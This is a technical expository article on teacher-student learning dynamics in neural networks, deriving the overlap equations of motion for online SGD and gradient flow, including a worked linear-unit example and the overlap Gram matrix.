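# Low-dimensional dynamics of teacher-student learning: overlap variables and the Gram matrix that preconditions them

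## Teachers, students and the overlaps between their weights

In the theory of neural networks, the teacher-student setting models learning with two networks. The teacher has fixed weights and supplies the correct output for any input. A training algorithm adjusts the student's weights, example by example, to bring the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. Because the teacher is a known rule, which real data rarely have, a theorist can ask how much of the rule the student has learned as well as how large its errors are.

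The setting also allows learning to be described with far fewer variables. A student with N inputs and K hidden units has NK weights, and N may be in the thousands. Under certain conditions, the student's average error depends on those weights only through a few inner products between weight vectors, called overlaps, and the overlaps obey their own equations. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, call this reduction the crux of the approach that the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla developed in the 1990s. The wider use of statistical physics to study learning began a little earlier. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) cites a 1989 paper by Gardner and Derrida as an early example, and lists continual learning (several tasks in succession), curriculum learning (examples in a chosen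 order) and transfer learning among recent applications.

### The two networks

Both networks take an input x, a list of N numbers, and return a single number. In between sits a layer of hidden units, K of them in the student and M in the teacher. Student unit i has a weight vector $w_i$ with N entries, and teacher unit n has a weight vector $w^*_n$ of the same length. Each unit first forms a weighted sum of the inputs, its field:

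$$\lambda_i = \frac{w_i \cdot x}{\sqrt N} \quad \text{(student)}, \qquad \rho_n = \frac{w^*_n \cdot x}{\sqrt N} \quad \text{(teacher)}.$$

The factor √N keeps the fields at a moderate size however long the input is. Each unit then applies a fixed activation function g to its field. In the simplest version, the network's output is the unweighted sum $\sum_i g(\lambda_i)$ for the student and $\sum_n g(\rho_n)$ for the teacher, and training changes only the vectors $w_i$. This is the soft committee machine, which Freeman and Saad (1997) credit to Biehl and Schwarze (1995). The hidden units are like committee members with equal votes, and "soft" means that a vote can take any value in a range, not only yes or no.

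Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied three activation functions: the S-shaped curve $g(x) = \mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, which rises from −1 to 1; the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise; and the linear function g(x) = x. Most of the older literature uses the error function, erf, because it gives closed formulas for the averages in the theory.

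The student's number of units, K, can differ from the teacher's, M. If K = M, the student can in principle copy the teacher exactly, and if K > M, it has more units than it needs. If K < M, the student generally cannot match the teacher, however long it trains.

### Online SGD and gradient flow

The loss on one example is half the squared difference between the two outputs. Its average over all possible inputs is the generalisation error:

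$$\epsilon_g = \tfrac12 \Big\langle \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(\lambda_i) - \sum_{n=1}^{M} g(\rho_n)\Big]^2 \Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over x.

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving the weights a small distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a single example, with Δ for the student's output minus the teacher's, the rule works out as

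$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\, g'(\lambda_i)\, \Delta\, x .$$

Each step adds a multiple of the current input to the weight vector of each student unit. The multiple is large when the student's error is large and the unit is on a steep part of its activation function.

Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD, also "one-pass" SGD) applies this rule to one example at a time and never reuses an example. Theorists measure its progress in learning time, α, the number of examples used divided by N. This unit is natural because a single step typically changes an inner product such as $w_i \cdot w^*_n / N$ by an amount of order 1/N, so a noticeable change takes about N steps. Zhou and colleagues point out that the assumption of endless fresh data is only an approximation for image classification, where training passes over the same pictures many times, but comes close to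 current practice for large language models, which are trained on most of their data only once or twice.

Gradient flow is a different idealisation. It uses the gradient of the average loss $\epsilon_g$ instead of the gradient of the loss on one example, and it takes the step size to zero, so the weights follow a smooth, deterministic path. The single-example gradient equals the gradient of $\epsilon_g$ plus an error whose mean is zero. At a fixed learning rate η, these errors still lengthen the student's weight vectors and add a term proportional to η² to the equations of motion for the overlaps, even when N is infinite.

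The difference fades at small η. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, note that when η is much smaller than 1 the learning rate only rescales time, so online SGD reduces to gradient flow on the average loss in the variable t = ηα. *Online Learning from Finite Training Sets* makes a related point about a fixed set of examples, where updating after each example is equivalent to updating on the summed error of the whole set only as η goes to zero. Saad and Solla's equations keep η finite, whereas Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, assume gradient flow for recurrent networks with N neurons.

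### The overlaps R, Q and T

An overlap is the inner product of two weight vectors divided by N. There are three tables of them:

$$R_{in} = \frac{w_i \cdot w^*_n}{N}, \qquad Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i \cdot w_k}{N}, \qquad T_{nm} = \frac{w^*_n \cdot w^*_m}{N}.$$

R contains the overlaps between student and teacher units, Q those between student units, and T those between teacher units. All overlaps are divided by N, so the diagonal entries $Q_{ii}$ and $T_{nn}$ are the squared lengths of the weight vectors divided by N. An entry $R_{in}$ depends on both the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and the cosine of that angle is $R_{in}/\sqrt{Q_{ii}T_{nn}}$.

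If every weight is initially drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the squared lengths start close to 1 and all other overlaps typically have size 1/√N. For MNIST digit images, which have N = 784 pixels, that is about 0.036, so the student's weight vectors start nearly at right angles to the teacher's.

Older papers use a different convention. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla absorb the √N into the weights, so their student vector $J_i$ equals $w_i/\sqrt N$ and they write $Q_{ik} = J_i \cdot J_k$ without dividing by $N$. The values of R, Q and T are the same in both conventions.

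The number of overlaps that change during training is easy to count. T is fixed. Q is symmetric, so it has K(K+1)/2 distinct entries, and R has KM. Three student units and three teacher units give 6 + 9 = 15 changing numbers. The student has 300 weights if N is 100 and three million if N is a million, and in both cases the overlaps number 15. (Goldt and colleagues count K² + KM equations, which would be 18 here, because they list $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ separately.)

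There are fewer overlaps than weights only while (K+1)/2 + M is smaller than N, so the saving depends on narrow hidden layers. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the hidden layers' width, and once these layers are about as wide as the input, there are at least as many overlaps as weights.

### Why the overlaps fix the average error

Fifteen numbers cannot specify three million weights, so many different students share the same R and Q. We still need to explain why those students all have the same generalisation error.

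Suppose that the N components of the input are independent normal (Gaussian) variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A field is a weighted sum of these components, so it too is Gaussian. The same goes for any weighted sum of several fields, which is what it means for the K + M fields to be jointly Gaussian. A jointly Gaussian set of variables with mean zero has a convenient property: its covariances, the average products of its members taken in pairs, determine its whole distribution. For one student field and one teacher field the covariance is

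$$\langle \lambda_i \rho_n \rangle = \frac1N \sum_{a,b} w_{ia}\, w^*_{nb}\, \langle x_a x_b \rangle = \frac1N \sum_a w_{ia}\, w^*_{na} = R_{in}.$$

The double sum collapses because $\langle x_a x_b\rangle$ is 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise. In the same way $\langle\lambda_i\lambda_k\rangle = Q_{ik}$ and $\langle\rho_n\rho_m\rangle = T_{nm}$. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, collect all of this in one covariance matrix for the fields:

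$$C = \begin{pmatrix} Q & R \\ R^{\mathsf T} & T \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss depends on the input only through the fields. An average over N input components therefore becomes an average over K + M fields, whose distribution depends only on Q, R and T. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) state in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* that, for fresh Gaussian examples, the weights affect the error and the dynamics only through these quantities.

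The same result follows from rotational symmetry. Standard Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so rotating all the weight vectors together does not change the average error. The error therefore depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, which the overlaps determine.

The first of two conditions is that the weights must be independent of the input. This holds automatically for the generalisation error, which is an average over new inputs with the weights fixed. It holds during training because online SGD uses a fresh example at every step. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024) relies on this in its derivation. If an example is repeated, the weights already depend on it, and the argument no longer applies without modification.

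The other condition is that the fields are Gaussian. With Gaussian inputs, this holds exactly at any N. With other inputs, it requires a central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many small and nearly independent terms is approximately Gaussian. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) uses a generalised version of the theorem for inputs with zero mean and finite covariance as N goes to infinity. Experiments are needed to determine whether the pixels in a photograph are close enough to independent for the theorem to apply.

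### The error formula for erf units

Multiplying out the square in $\epsilon_g$ leaves averages of one kind only, $\langle g(u)g(v)\rangle$, where u and v are two fields. For $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ there is a short way to compute them. If z is a standard normal variable, the average of sign(u + z) over z is exactly g(u). So $\langle g(u)g(v)\rangle$ equals the average of sign(u + z)·sign(v + z′), with independent z and z′. The added noise raises each variance by 1 and leaves the covariance alone. For two zero-mean jointly Gaussian variables with correlation r, the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin r, a classical result. Hence

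$$\langle g(u)g(v)\rangle = \frac2\pi \arcsin \frac{\langle uv\rangle}{\sqrt{1+\langle u^2\rangle}\,\sqrt{1+\langle v^2\rangle}}.$$

Putting in the overlaps gives the formula that Saad and Solla used:

$$\epsilon_g = \frac1\pi \Big\{ \sum_{i,k} \arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+Q_{kk}}} + \sum_{n,m} \arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}} - 2\sum_{i,n} \arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}} \Big\}.$$

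Take one student unit and one teacher unit, with Q = T = 1. The Q and T terms each contribute arcsin(1/2) = π/6, and the formula shrinks to

$$\epsilon_g = \frac13 - \frac2\pi \arcsin\frac R2 .$$

The error is 1/3 at R = 0, where the two weight vectors are at right angles, and 0 at R = 1, where the vectors coincide and arcsin(1/2) is π/6 again.

The value 1/3 can be checked independently. When a field has variance 1, the output of this activation function is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3. At R = 0 the two outputs are independent, so half the mean squared difference is ½(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3.

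The error depends on the length of the student's weight vector as well as its direction. A student whose weights are all zero has Q = R = 0 and an error of 1/6, half that of a full-length student at right angles to the teacher. Both have R = 0, so R alone does not determine the error. With three teacher units and three student units, whose weight vectors all have squared length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, the error is 1.

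The arcsine is specific to erf, but the error can be written in terms of overlaps for other activation functions too. For linear units, $\langle g(u)g(v)\rangle$ is the covariance of $u$ and $v$, and the one-unit error becomes ½(Q + T − 2R). Each average involves only two Gaussian variables, and Milanesio and colleagues note that a computer can evaluate or approximate it when no closed formula exists.

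### The name "order parameter"

Most of this literature calls the overlaps order parameters, a term from the physics of phase transitions. In iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation, a single quantity that summarises the directions of an enormous number of atomic magnets. Without an outside magnetic field, it is zero above a critical temperature and grows from zero as the iron cools below it. The overlap between student and teacher is somewhat similar, because it is near zero for a random student and large for one that has found the teacher's direction. *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025), which uses the teacher-student language for a different inference problem, suggests calling the overlap "magnetization".

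In one line of work the analogy is literal. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* treats trained students as a physical system in equilibrium at high temperature and finds a phase transition from students whose hidden units are all alike to students whose units have each aligned with a particular teacher unit. Milanesio and colleagues still call the name "order parameter" slightly improper, and it does seem a poor fit for Q, since the length of a weight vector does not by itself identify a phase.

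The error formula takes the overlaps as given, but training changes them at every step. We therefore need to know how they change, and whether their rates of change depend only on the overlaps, so that the individual weights can drop out of the calculation. The gradient of $\epsilon_g$ with respect to the overlaps is not enough to determine these rates, because under gradient flow the overlap Gram matrix multiplies it. Ger and Barak compute this matrix for their recurrent networks. We also need to know when we can treat the fields as Gaussian, since real training reuses its examples and real inputs are not Gaussian noise.

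## How the equations of motion for the overlaps are derived

Each training example slightly changes the student's weight vectors, and therefore R and Q. To derive the equations of motion, we calculate the change from one example, average it over the input distribution, and let N go to infinity with the learning time α fixed. Biehl and Schwarze (1995), in *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, derived deterministic differential equations for the overlaps in this limit. Goldt and colleagues credit the complete set of equations to a series of papers by Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler. The calculation has changed little since, and Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, use almost the same steps for students whose teacher drifts during training.

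### The change from a single example

With $w_i'$ for the updated weight vector of student unit i, the online SGD rule is

$$w_i' = w_i - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\, g'(\lambda_i)\,\Delta\, x ,$$

where Δ is again the student's output minus the teacher's. Take the inner product of both sides with the teacher vector $w^*_n$ and divide by N. The left side becomes the new value of $R_{in}$. On the right, x appears only in the product $w^*_n\cdot x$, which is $\sqrt N\,\rho_n$. So

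$$R_{in}' - R_{in} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\, g'(\lambda_i)\,\Delta\,\rho_n .$$

This is exact for any N. For $Q_{ik}$ both vectors move, and multiplying out $w_i'\cdot w_k'$ gives an extra term:

$$Q_{ik}' - Q_{ik} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,\Delta\,\big[g'(\lambda_i)\lambda_k + g'(\lambda_k)\lambda_i\big] + \frac{\eta^2}{N}\, g'(\lambda_i)\,g'(\lambda_k)\,\Delta^2\,\frac{|x|^2}{N} .$$

(Saad and Solla define the error as teacher minus student, so their equations have plus signs where these have minus signs.)

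The input enters only through the fields and its squared length $|x|^2$. Since $|x|^2$ is a sum of N squares, each with mean 1, $|x|^2/N$ has mean 1. For Gaussian inputs, the standard deviation of this ratio is $\sqrt{2/N}$, about 0.05 when N = 784, so we can replace the ratio by 1 when N is large.

### Why only Q has a term in η²

R is linear in the student's weights because the teacher's vector is fixed, while Q is quadratic in them, so the update to Q contains an η² term. The reason we have to keep this term is less obvious, since in ordinary calculus the square of a small step is negligible.

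The reason is that the steps are short compared with $w_i$ but very numerous, and they point in nearly random directions. An input has length about √N, so one update moves $w_i$ by about $\eta\,|g'(\lambda_i)\Delta|$, which does not shrink as N grows. Suppose N = 10,000, $w_i$ has length 100 (so $Q_{ii}=1$), and each step has length 1. A step in a random direction is almost at right angles to $w_i$, so by Pythagoras' theorem it adds about 1 to the squared length, which starts at 10,000. After 10,000 steps, a learning time of α = 1, the squared length has doubled and $Q_{ii}$ is 2. The components of these steps along the teacher's vector have random signs and largely cancel, so only their average contributes to R.

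The overlap $Q_{ik}$ between two different student units also has an η² term, because each step changes both weight vectors by multiples of the same x.

Reents and Urbanczik (1998) make the general point in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning* that the limit of large N differs from an ordinary limit of small steps, because the term in the increment with an additional factor of 1/N usually leaves a finite contribution.

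If the teacher's labels contain independent noise of variance σ², the noise averages out of every term that is linear in Δ. The η² term is quadratic in Δ, so the noise adds $\eta^2\sigma^2\langle g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\rangle$ to the equation for $Q_{ik}$. Averaging each update over a mini-batch of b fresh examples reduces the η² term per update by a factor of b, because independent inputs are nearly orthogonal. In simulations with noisy teachers, Goldt and colleagues found that larger mini-batches lowered the final error, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point helped little.

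### From steps to differential equations

Now average both increments over the new input x, with the weights held fixed. Each average is 1/N times some function of the current weights, and each example advances α by exactly 1/N. The ratio of the two is a rate of change, and as N grows it becomes a derivative:

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha} = -\eta\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,\Delta\,\rho_n\rangle,$$

$$\frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha} = -\eta\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,\Delta\,\lambda_k\rangle - \eta\,\langle g'(\lambda_k)\,\Delta\,\lambda_i\rangle + \eta^2\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,g'(\lambda_k)\,\Delta^2\rangle .$$

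Weight decay and random drift of the teacher are also easy to add. Weight decay multiplies every student vector by 1 − γ/N before each update. This multiplies R by the same factor and Q by its square, so Straat and colleagues subtract γR from the first equation and 2γQ from the second. If the teacher vectors drift randomly, so that their overlap with their starting positions decays at rate δ, the first equation gains a term −δR and the second is unchanged.

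These equations contain only averages, whereas a real training run uses one particular sequence of examples. The two agree for large N because the average changes add up faster than the fluctuations around them. Training for a time α uses αN examples. The average change per example is of size 1/N, so these changes add up to order α. The fluctuations are also of size 1/N, but each has mean zero whatever happened before, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of examples, to about $\sqrt{\alpha N}/N = \sqrt{\alpha/N}$. With N = 10,000 and α = 1, that is about 0.01. Physicists call quantities whose fluctuations vanish in this way self-averaging.

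This rough argument ignores the feedback by which an early departure changes the later rates and may make the trajectory drift further away. Reents and Urbanczik account for this feedback. They bound the variance by a quantity proportional to 1/N that grows exponentially with α, provided the starting values and the average increments are close enough to their limits. The bound therefore guarantees agreement for large N over any fixed learning time, but is weak for long runs.

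They also need a limit on how fast the steps can grow with the overlaps, and they construct an example to show why. A vector with squared length NQ moves at each step by $(Q-1)\,x/\sqrt N$. The average change in Q comes entirely from the squared length of the step, which gives $dQ/d\alpha = (Q-1)^2$. Starting from Q = 0, nearly every run follows the solution Q = α/(1+α), which slowly approaches 1. But a very large first step is possible, and it sets off runaway growth. Such steps are extremely rare, yet they make the average of Q over all runs diverge as N grows. The differential equation therefore describes a typical run but not the average over runs.

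### Gaussian averages for erf units

The right-hand sides still contain averages over inputs, which must be evaluated as integrals. These averages depend only on the overlaps, because R, Q and T fix the distribution of the Gaussian fields, so the equations close.

Writing out Δ turns the equation for R into a sum of averages of three fields each:

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha} = \eta\Big[\sum_{m} \langle g'(\lambda_i)\,\rho_n\, g(\rho_m)\rangle - \sum_{j} \langle g'(\lambda_i)\,\rho_n\, g(\lambda_j)\rangle\Big].$$

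Every term has the form $I_3=\langle g'(a)\,b\,g(c)\rangle$, where a, b and c are fields with covariances $C_{aa}$, $C_{ab}$ and so on. For $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ the integral takes only a few lines, using a standard rule for Gaussian variables called integration by parts, or Stein's lemma:

$$\langle b\,h(a,c)\rangle = C_{ab}\Big\langle\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\Big\rangle + C_{bc}\Big\langle\frac{\partial h}{\partial c}\Big\rangle .$$

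The derivative of g is the bell curve $g'(a)=\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-a^2/2}$, so $g''(a) = -a\,g'(a)$. Put $h=g'(a)g(c)$ and write J for $\langle g'(a)g'(c)\rangle$ and A for $\langle a\,g'(a)g(c)\rangle$. The rule gives

$$I_3 = C_{bc}\,J - C_{ab}\,A .$$

Using the rule once more, with a in place of b, gives $A = C_{ac}J - C_{aa}A$, and hence $A = C_{ac}J/(1+C_{aa})$. Only J is left. It is 2/π times the average of $e^{-(a^2+c^2)/2}$, an ordinary Gaussian integral:

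$$J=\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+C_{aa})(1+C_{cc})-C_{ac}^2}} .$$

Putting the pieces together,

$$I_3 = \frac{2}{\pi}\;\frac{C_{bc}(1+C_{aa}) - C_{ab}C_{ac}}{(1+C_{aa})\sqrt{(1+C_{aa})(1+C_{cc})-C_{ac}^2}} ,$$

which is the formula that Saad and Solla use. The covariances come straight from the tables of overlaps. In $\langle g'(\lambda_i)\rho_n g(\lambda_j)\rangle$, for instance, $C_{aa}=Q_{ii}$, $C_{ab}=R_{in}$, $C_{ac}=Q_{ij}$, $C_{bc}=R_{jn}$ and $C_{cc}=Q_{jj}$.

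For one student unit and one teacher unit with T = 1, the equation for R becomes

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \frac{2\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{1+Q-R^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}} - \frac{R}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right].$$

A student that starts at right angles to the teacher, with R = 0 and Q = 1, gains overlap at the rate η/π, or about 0.32η. At R = Q = 1, both terms in the bracket equal $1/\sqrt3$, so R stops changing, as it should.

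The terms in dQ/dα that are linear in η involve the same $I_3$. The η² term contains averages of four fields, $\langle g'(a)g'(b)g(c)g(d)\rangle$. The product $g'(a)g'(b)$ is proportional to $e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2}$, and multiplying a Gaussian density by this factor gives another Gaussian density with smaller covariances. The average of g(c)g(d) under the new density is therefore an arcsine, as in the error formula, but with the reduced covariances. With three units in each network, each entry of Q requires 36 of these four-field averages before equal terms are combined. A computer can sum them easily, and no average over N-dimensional inputs remains.

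Other activation functions need their own integrals. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, found a closed formula for the three-field average of ReLU units. They included the η² term only for a single student unit and a single teacher unit. For larger networks, they dropped it and studied the limit of small η.

### Trainable second-layer weights

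In a soft committee machine every hidden unit has the same vote. Suppose instead that the student's output is $\sum_i v_i\,g(\lambda_i)$ and the teacher's is $\sum_n v^*_n\,g(\rho_n)$, and that training adjusts the $v_i$ as well. With a second learning rate $\eta_v$, the update is $v_i' = v_i - (\eta_v/N)\,g(\lambda_i)\Delta$. Averaging as before gives

$$\frac{dv_i}{d\alpha} = -\eta_v\langle g(\lambda_i)\,\Delta\rangle = \eta_v\Big[\sum_n v^*_n\langle g(\lambda_i)g(\rho_n)\rangle - \sum_j v_j\langle g(\lambda_i)g(\lambda_j)\rangle\Big].$$

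For erf units these averages are the arcsines of the error formula, so no new integral is needed. Each $v_i$ is a single number and becomes a variable alongside the overlaps. Its equation has no $\eta_v^2$ term because it describes $v_i$ itself rather than a squared quantity. In the equations for the overlaps, Δ now contains the second-layer weights, dR/dα gains a factor $v_i$, the two linear terms of $dQ_{ik}/d\alpha$ gain $v_i$ and $v_k$, and the η² term gains $v_iv_k$.

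The factor 1/N in the update of $v_i$ is a choice that makes the second layer learn on the same timescale as the overlaps and lets the $v_i$ self-average. Endres and Riegler (1999), in *Learning dynamics on different timescales*, show that it also makes learning slower than necessary. In a network with one hidden unit, they found that the student can learn the rule for any value of $\eta_v$ as long as the first-layer learning rate stays below a critical value, and that for most such rates, convergence is fastest as $\eta_v$ goes to infinity. They took this to mean that the second-layer steps were too small by a power of N, and dropped the 1/N.

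The second-layer weight then changes noticeably with every example and no longer self-averages. Within a few examples, it settles to a distribution that depends on the current R and Q. The equations for R and Q still hold, but their right-hand sides must also be averaged over this distribution, which Endres and Riegler approximate as Gaussian based on their simulations. With N = 100 and 100 runs, the simulated errors agreed well with this reduced description.

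### A single linear unit

With linear units we can solve everything by hand. Take one student unit and one teacher unit with g(x) = x and T = 1. Then g′ = 1 and Δ = λ − ρ, and the averages are just covariances: $\langle\lambda^2\rangle=Q$, $\langle\lambda\rho\rangle=R$ and $\langle\rho^2\rangle=1$. The equations become

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \eta(1-R), \qquad \frac{dQ}{d\alpha} = 2\eta(R-Q) + \eta^2(Q-2R+1).$$

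The generalisation error is $\epsilon_g=\tfrac12(Q-2R+1)$. Differentiating it and inserting the two equations gives

$$\frac{d\epsilon_g}{d\alpha} = \tfrac12\frac{dQ}{d\alpha} - \frac{dR}{d\alpha} = -\eta(2-\eta)\,\epsilon_g .$$

So the error decays exponentially at the rate η(2 − η). The rate is highest at η = 1 and falls to zero at η = 2. Above η = 2 it is negative, and the error grows. Without the η² term, as in gradient flow, the rate would be 2η, and raising the learning rate would always make the error decay faster.

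A student with a random start has R close to 0 and Q close to 1, so its error starts at 1. The overlaps then evolve as $R = 1-e^{-\eta\alpha}$ and $Q = 2\epsilon_g + 2R - 1$. The table gives their values at α = 2, which is 2,000 examples if N = 1,000.

| η | Decay rate η(2 − η) | R | Q | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
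| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 2.96 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | −0.44 | 0.99 | 5.80 | 2.41 |

R approaches 1 at every learning rate, and does so faster for larger η, so when training fails, the failure is entirely in Q. At η = 2.2 the student's component along the teacher is nearly correct, but its component orthogonal to the teacher has grown large because the η² term increases it faster than the linear terms reduce it. The rates 0.5 and 1.5 give the same error, although the student is too short at 0.5 and too long at 1.5. At η = 1 the student's length stays constant.

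The error falls to 1% of its initial value after a learning time of ln(100) divided by the decay rate. For N = 1,000, this takes about 4,600 examples at η = 1 and about 24,000 at η = 0.1.

The limit of 2 follows more directly from the student's error on the example it has just seen, which is (1 − η)Δ after the update if $|x|^2=N$. This error is zero at η = 1, as large as before but with the opposite sign at η = 2, and larger than before when η exceeds 2. Each step multiplies the component of $w-w^*$ along x by 1 − η and leaves the other components unchanged. The component along x accounts for 1/N of the squared length on average, so the generalization error shrinks by a fraction $[1-(1-\eta)^2]/N = \eta(2-\eta)/N$ per example, the same rate as before.

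Label noise of variance σ² adds η²σ² to dQ/dα. The error then levels off at ησ²/(4 − 2η), which diverges at η = 2, as expected. This residual error is 0.026σ² at η = 0.1 and 0.5σ² at η = 1, so the learning rate that gives the fastest learning also leaves about nineteen times as much error as η = 0.1. Goldt and colleagues obtained the same expression as a special case of their formula for linear networks with many units.

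Nonlinear units also have critical learning rates. Biehl and Schwarze found that the error of a single sigmoidal unit decays exponentially when η is small enough, and that perfect learning becomes impossible above a critical value. For a single erf unit with T = 1, a formula from Goldt and colleagues gives a critical value of about 4.06. This is higher than for a linear unit because the slope of an erf unit is below 1 everywhere, which makes its steps smaller. For a single ReLU unit, Straat and Biehl found a critical rate of exactly 2. Close to the solution, a ReLU student and its teacher are active on the same half of the inputs, where they behave like linear units, and inactive on the other half. The two decay rates that Straat and Biehl calculate are therefore half those of the linear unit, and the critical value is the same.

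### Where each assumption enters

| Assumption | Step that needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples | Averaging over x with the weights held fixed | The weights already depend on x, so the covariances of the fields on a training example are no longer Q and R |
| Uncorrelated input components with mean 0 and variance 1 | Equating the covariances of the fields with R, Q and T | The covariances of the inputs enter the equations, along with quantities other than the overlaps |
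| Gaussian fields | Evaluating the averages of nonlinear functions | The averages depend on more than the covariances |
| Few hidden units (K and M fixed as N grows) | Neglecting the fluctuations of all overlaps together | The number of overlaps grows with N, and many small fluctuations can add up |
| Large N | Setting $\lvert x\rvert^2/N$ to 1, neglecting fluctuations, turning differences into derivatives and, for non-Gaussian inputs, treating the fields as Gaussian | Single runs scatter around the solution, and the average rates shift slightly |

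The equations for a linear unit use only the covariances of the fields, so the fields need not be Gaussian. If each input component is +1 or −1 at random, then $|x|^2$ is exactly N, and the average error falls by exactly the fraction η(2 − η)/N per example. This holds at any N, even at N = 2, where the fields are far from Gaussian. With Gaussian inputs, $|x|^2$ fluctuates, and the average error stops falling at η = 2N/(N + 2) (about 1.96 for N = 100) instead of at η = 2.

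## The Gram matrix that converts a loss gradient into overlap motion

In the previous section, we found the motion of R and Q by averaging the change from one example. Under gradient flow, the derivation is shorter. The error formula gives the loss as a function of the overlaps, so we can differentiate it with respect to R and Q, and one matrix converts those derivatives into the rates at which R and Q change. Ger and Barak set out the calculation in this form for recurrent networks. The teacher-student version follows the same steps, except that the teacher's vectors are fixed.

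### From weights to overlaps

Collect all the student's weights in one long vector θ and the changing overlaps in a short vector σ. The overlap Jacobian D = ∂σ/∂θ has one row per overlap and one column per weight. With three student units, three teacher units and N = 1,000, that makes 15 rows and 3,000 columns. Since the loss L depends on the weights only through the overlaps, the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta L = D^{\mathsf T}\nabla_\sigma L$. Gradient flow sets $d\theta/dt=-\nabla_\theta L$, and D converts the velocity of the weights into the velocity of the overlaps:

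$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = D\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -DD^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_\sigma L = -G\,\nabla_\sigma L, \qquad G = DD^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each row of D is the gradient of one overlap with respect to the weights, and each entry of the overlap Gram matrix G is the inner product of two of these rows. The entry is large when the same small change in the weights strongly alters both overlaps. Because G is a matrix of inner products, it is positive semidefinite, meaning that $x^{\mathsf T}Gx$ is never negative. The loss changes at the rate $dL/dt = -(\nabla_\sigma L)^{\mathsf T}G\,\nabla_\sigma L$, so it never rises.

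In the rows of D, the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $w^*_n/N$ for $R_{in}$, $w_k/N$ for $Q_{ik}$, and $2w_i/N$ for $Q_{ii}$. Inner products of these vectors are overlaps multiplied by 1/N. We absorb the 1/N into the unit of time by setting $d\theta/dt=-N\nabla_\theta L$, as *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) does in a similar derivation. From here on, t is this rescaled time, which equals ηα in the notation of online SGD, and G leaves out the 1/N. The entries of G are as follows, where i, k and l are different student units.

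| Pair of overlaps | Entry of G |
|---|---|
| $R_{in}$ and $R_{im}$ | $T_{nm}$ |
| $R_{in}$ and $Q_{ii}$ | $2R_{in}$ |
| $R_{in}$ and $Q_{ik}$ | $R_{kn}$ |
| $Q_{ii}$ with itself | $4Q_{ii}$ |
| $Q_{ik}$ with itself | $Q_{ii}+Q_{kk}$ |
| $Q_{ii}$ and $Q_{ik}$ | $2Q_{ik}$ |
| $Q_{ik}$ and $Q_{il}$ | $Q_{kl}$ |
| Overlaps with no student unit in common | 0 |

Every entry of $G$ is an overlap or a sum of overlaps, so the right-hand side of $d\sigma/dt=-G\nabla_\sigma L$ depends only on the overlaps and the equations close. This step holds at any $N$ and for any input distribution. The Gaussian assumption is used earlier, to make $L$ a function of the overlaps.

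The closure follows from symmetry as well as from the algebra. Rotations and reflections that leave every teacher vector in place change the student's weights but not R or Q, and any other smooth function of the weights that they leave unchanged is a function of R and Q. *P-matrices in orbit spaces and invariant theory* (Talamini, 2006) reviews the general result. These rotations and reflections transform the overlaps' gradients in the same way as the weights, so the inner products between those gradients stay the same. The entries of G are therefore functions of R and Q, whatever the details of D.

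### The teacher-student equations in matrix form

A 15 × 15 matrix is awkward to write out, but the equations also have a compact form. Define two tables of loss derivatives:

$$A_{ik}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q_{ik}}\ (i\neq k),\qquad A_{ii}=2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q_{ii}},\qquad B_{in}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_{in}} .$$

Here $Q_{ik}$ and $Q_{ki}$ count as one variable. With the rows of D given above, gradient flow moves each student vector by

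$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\sum_k A_{ik}\,w_k - \sum_n B_{in}\,w^*_n .$$

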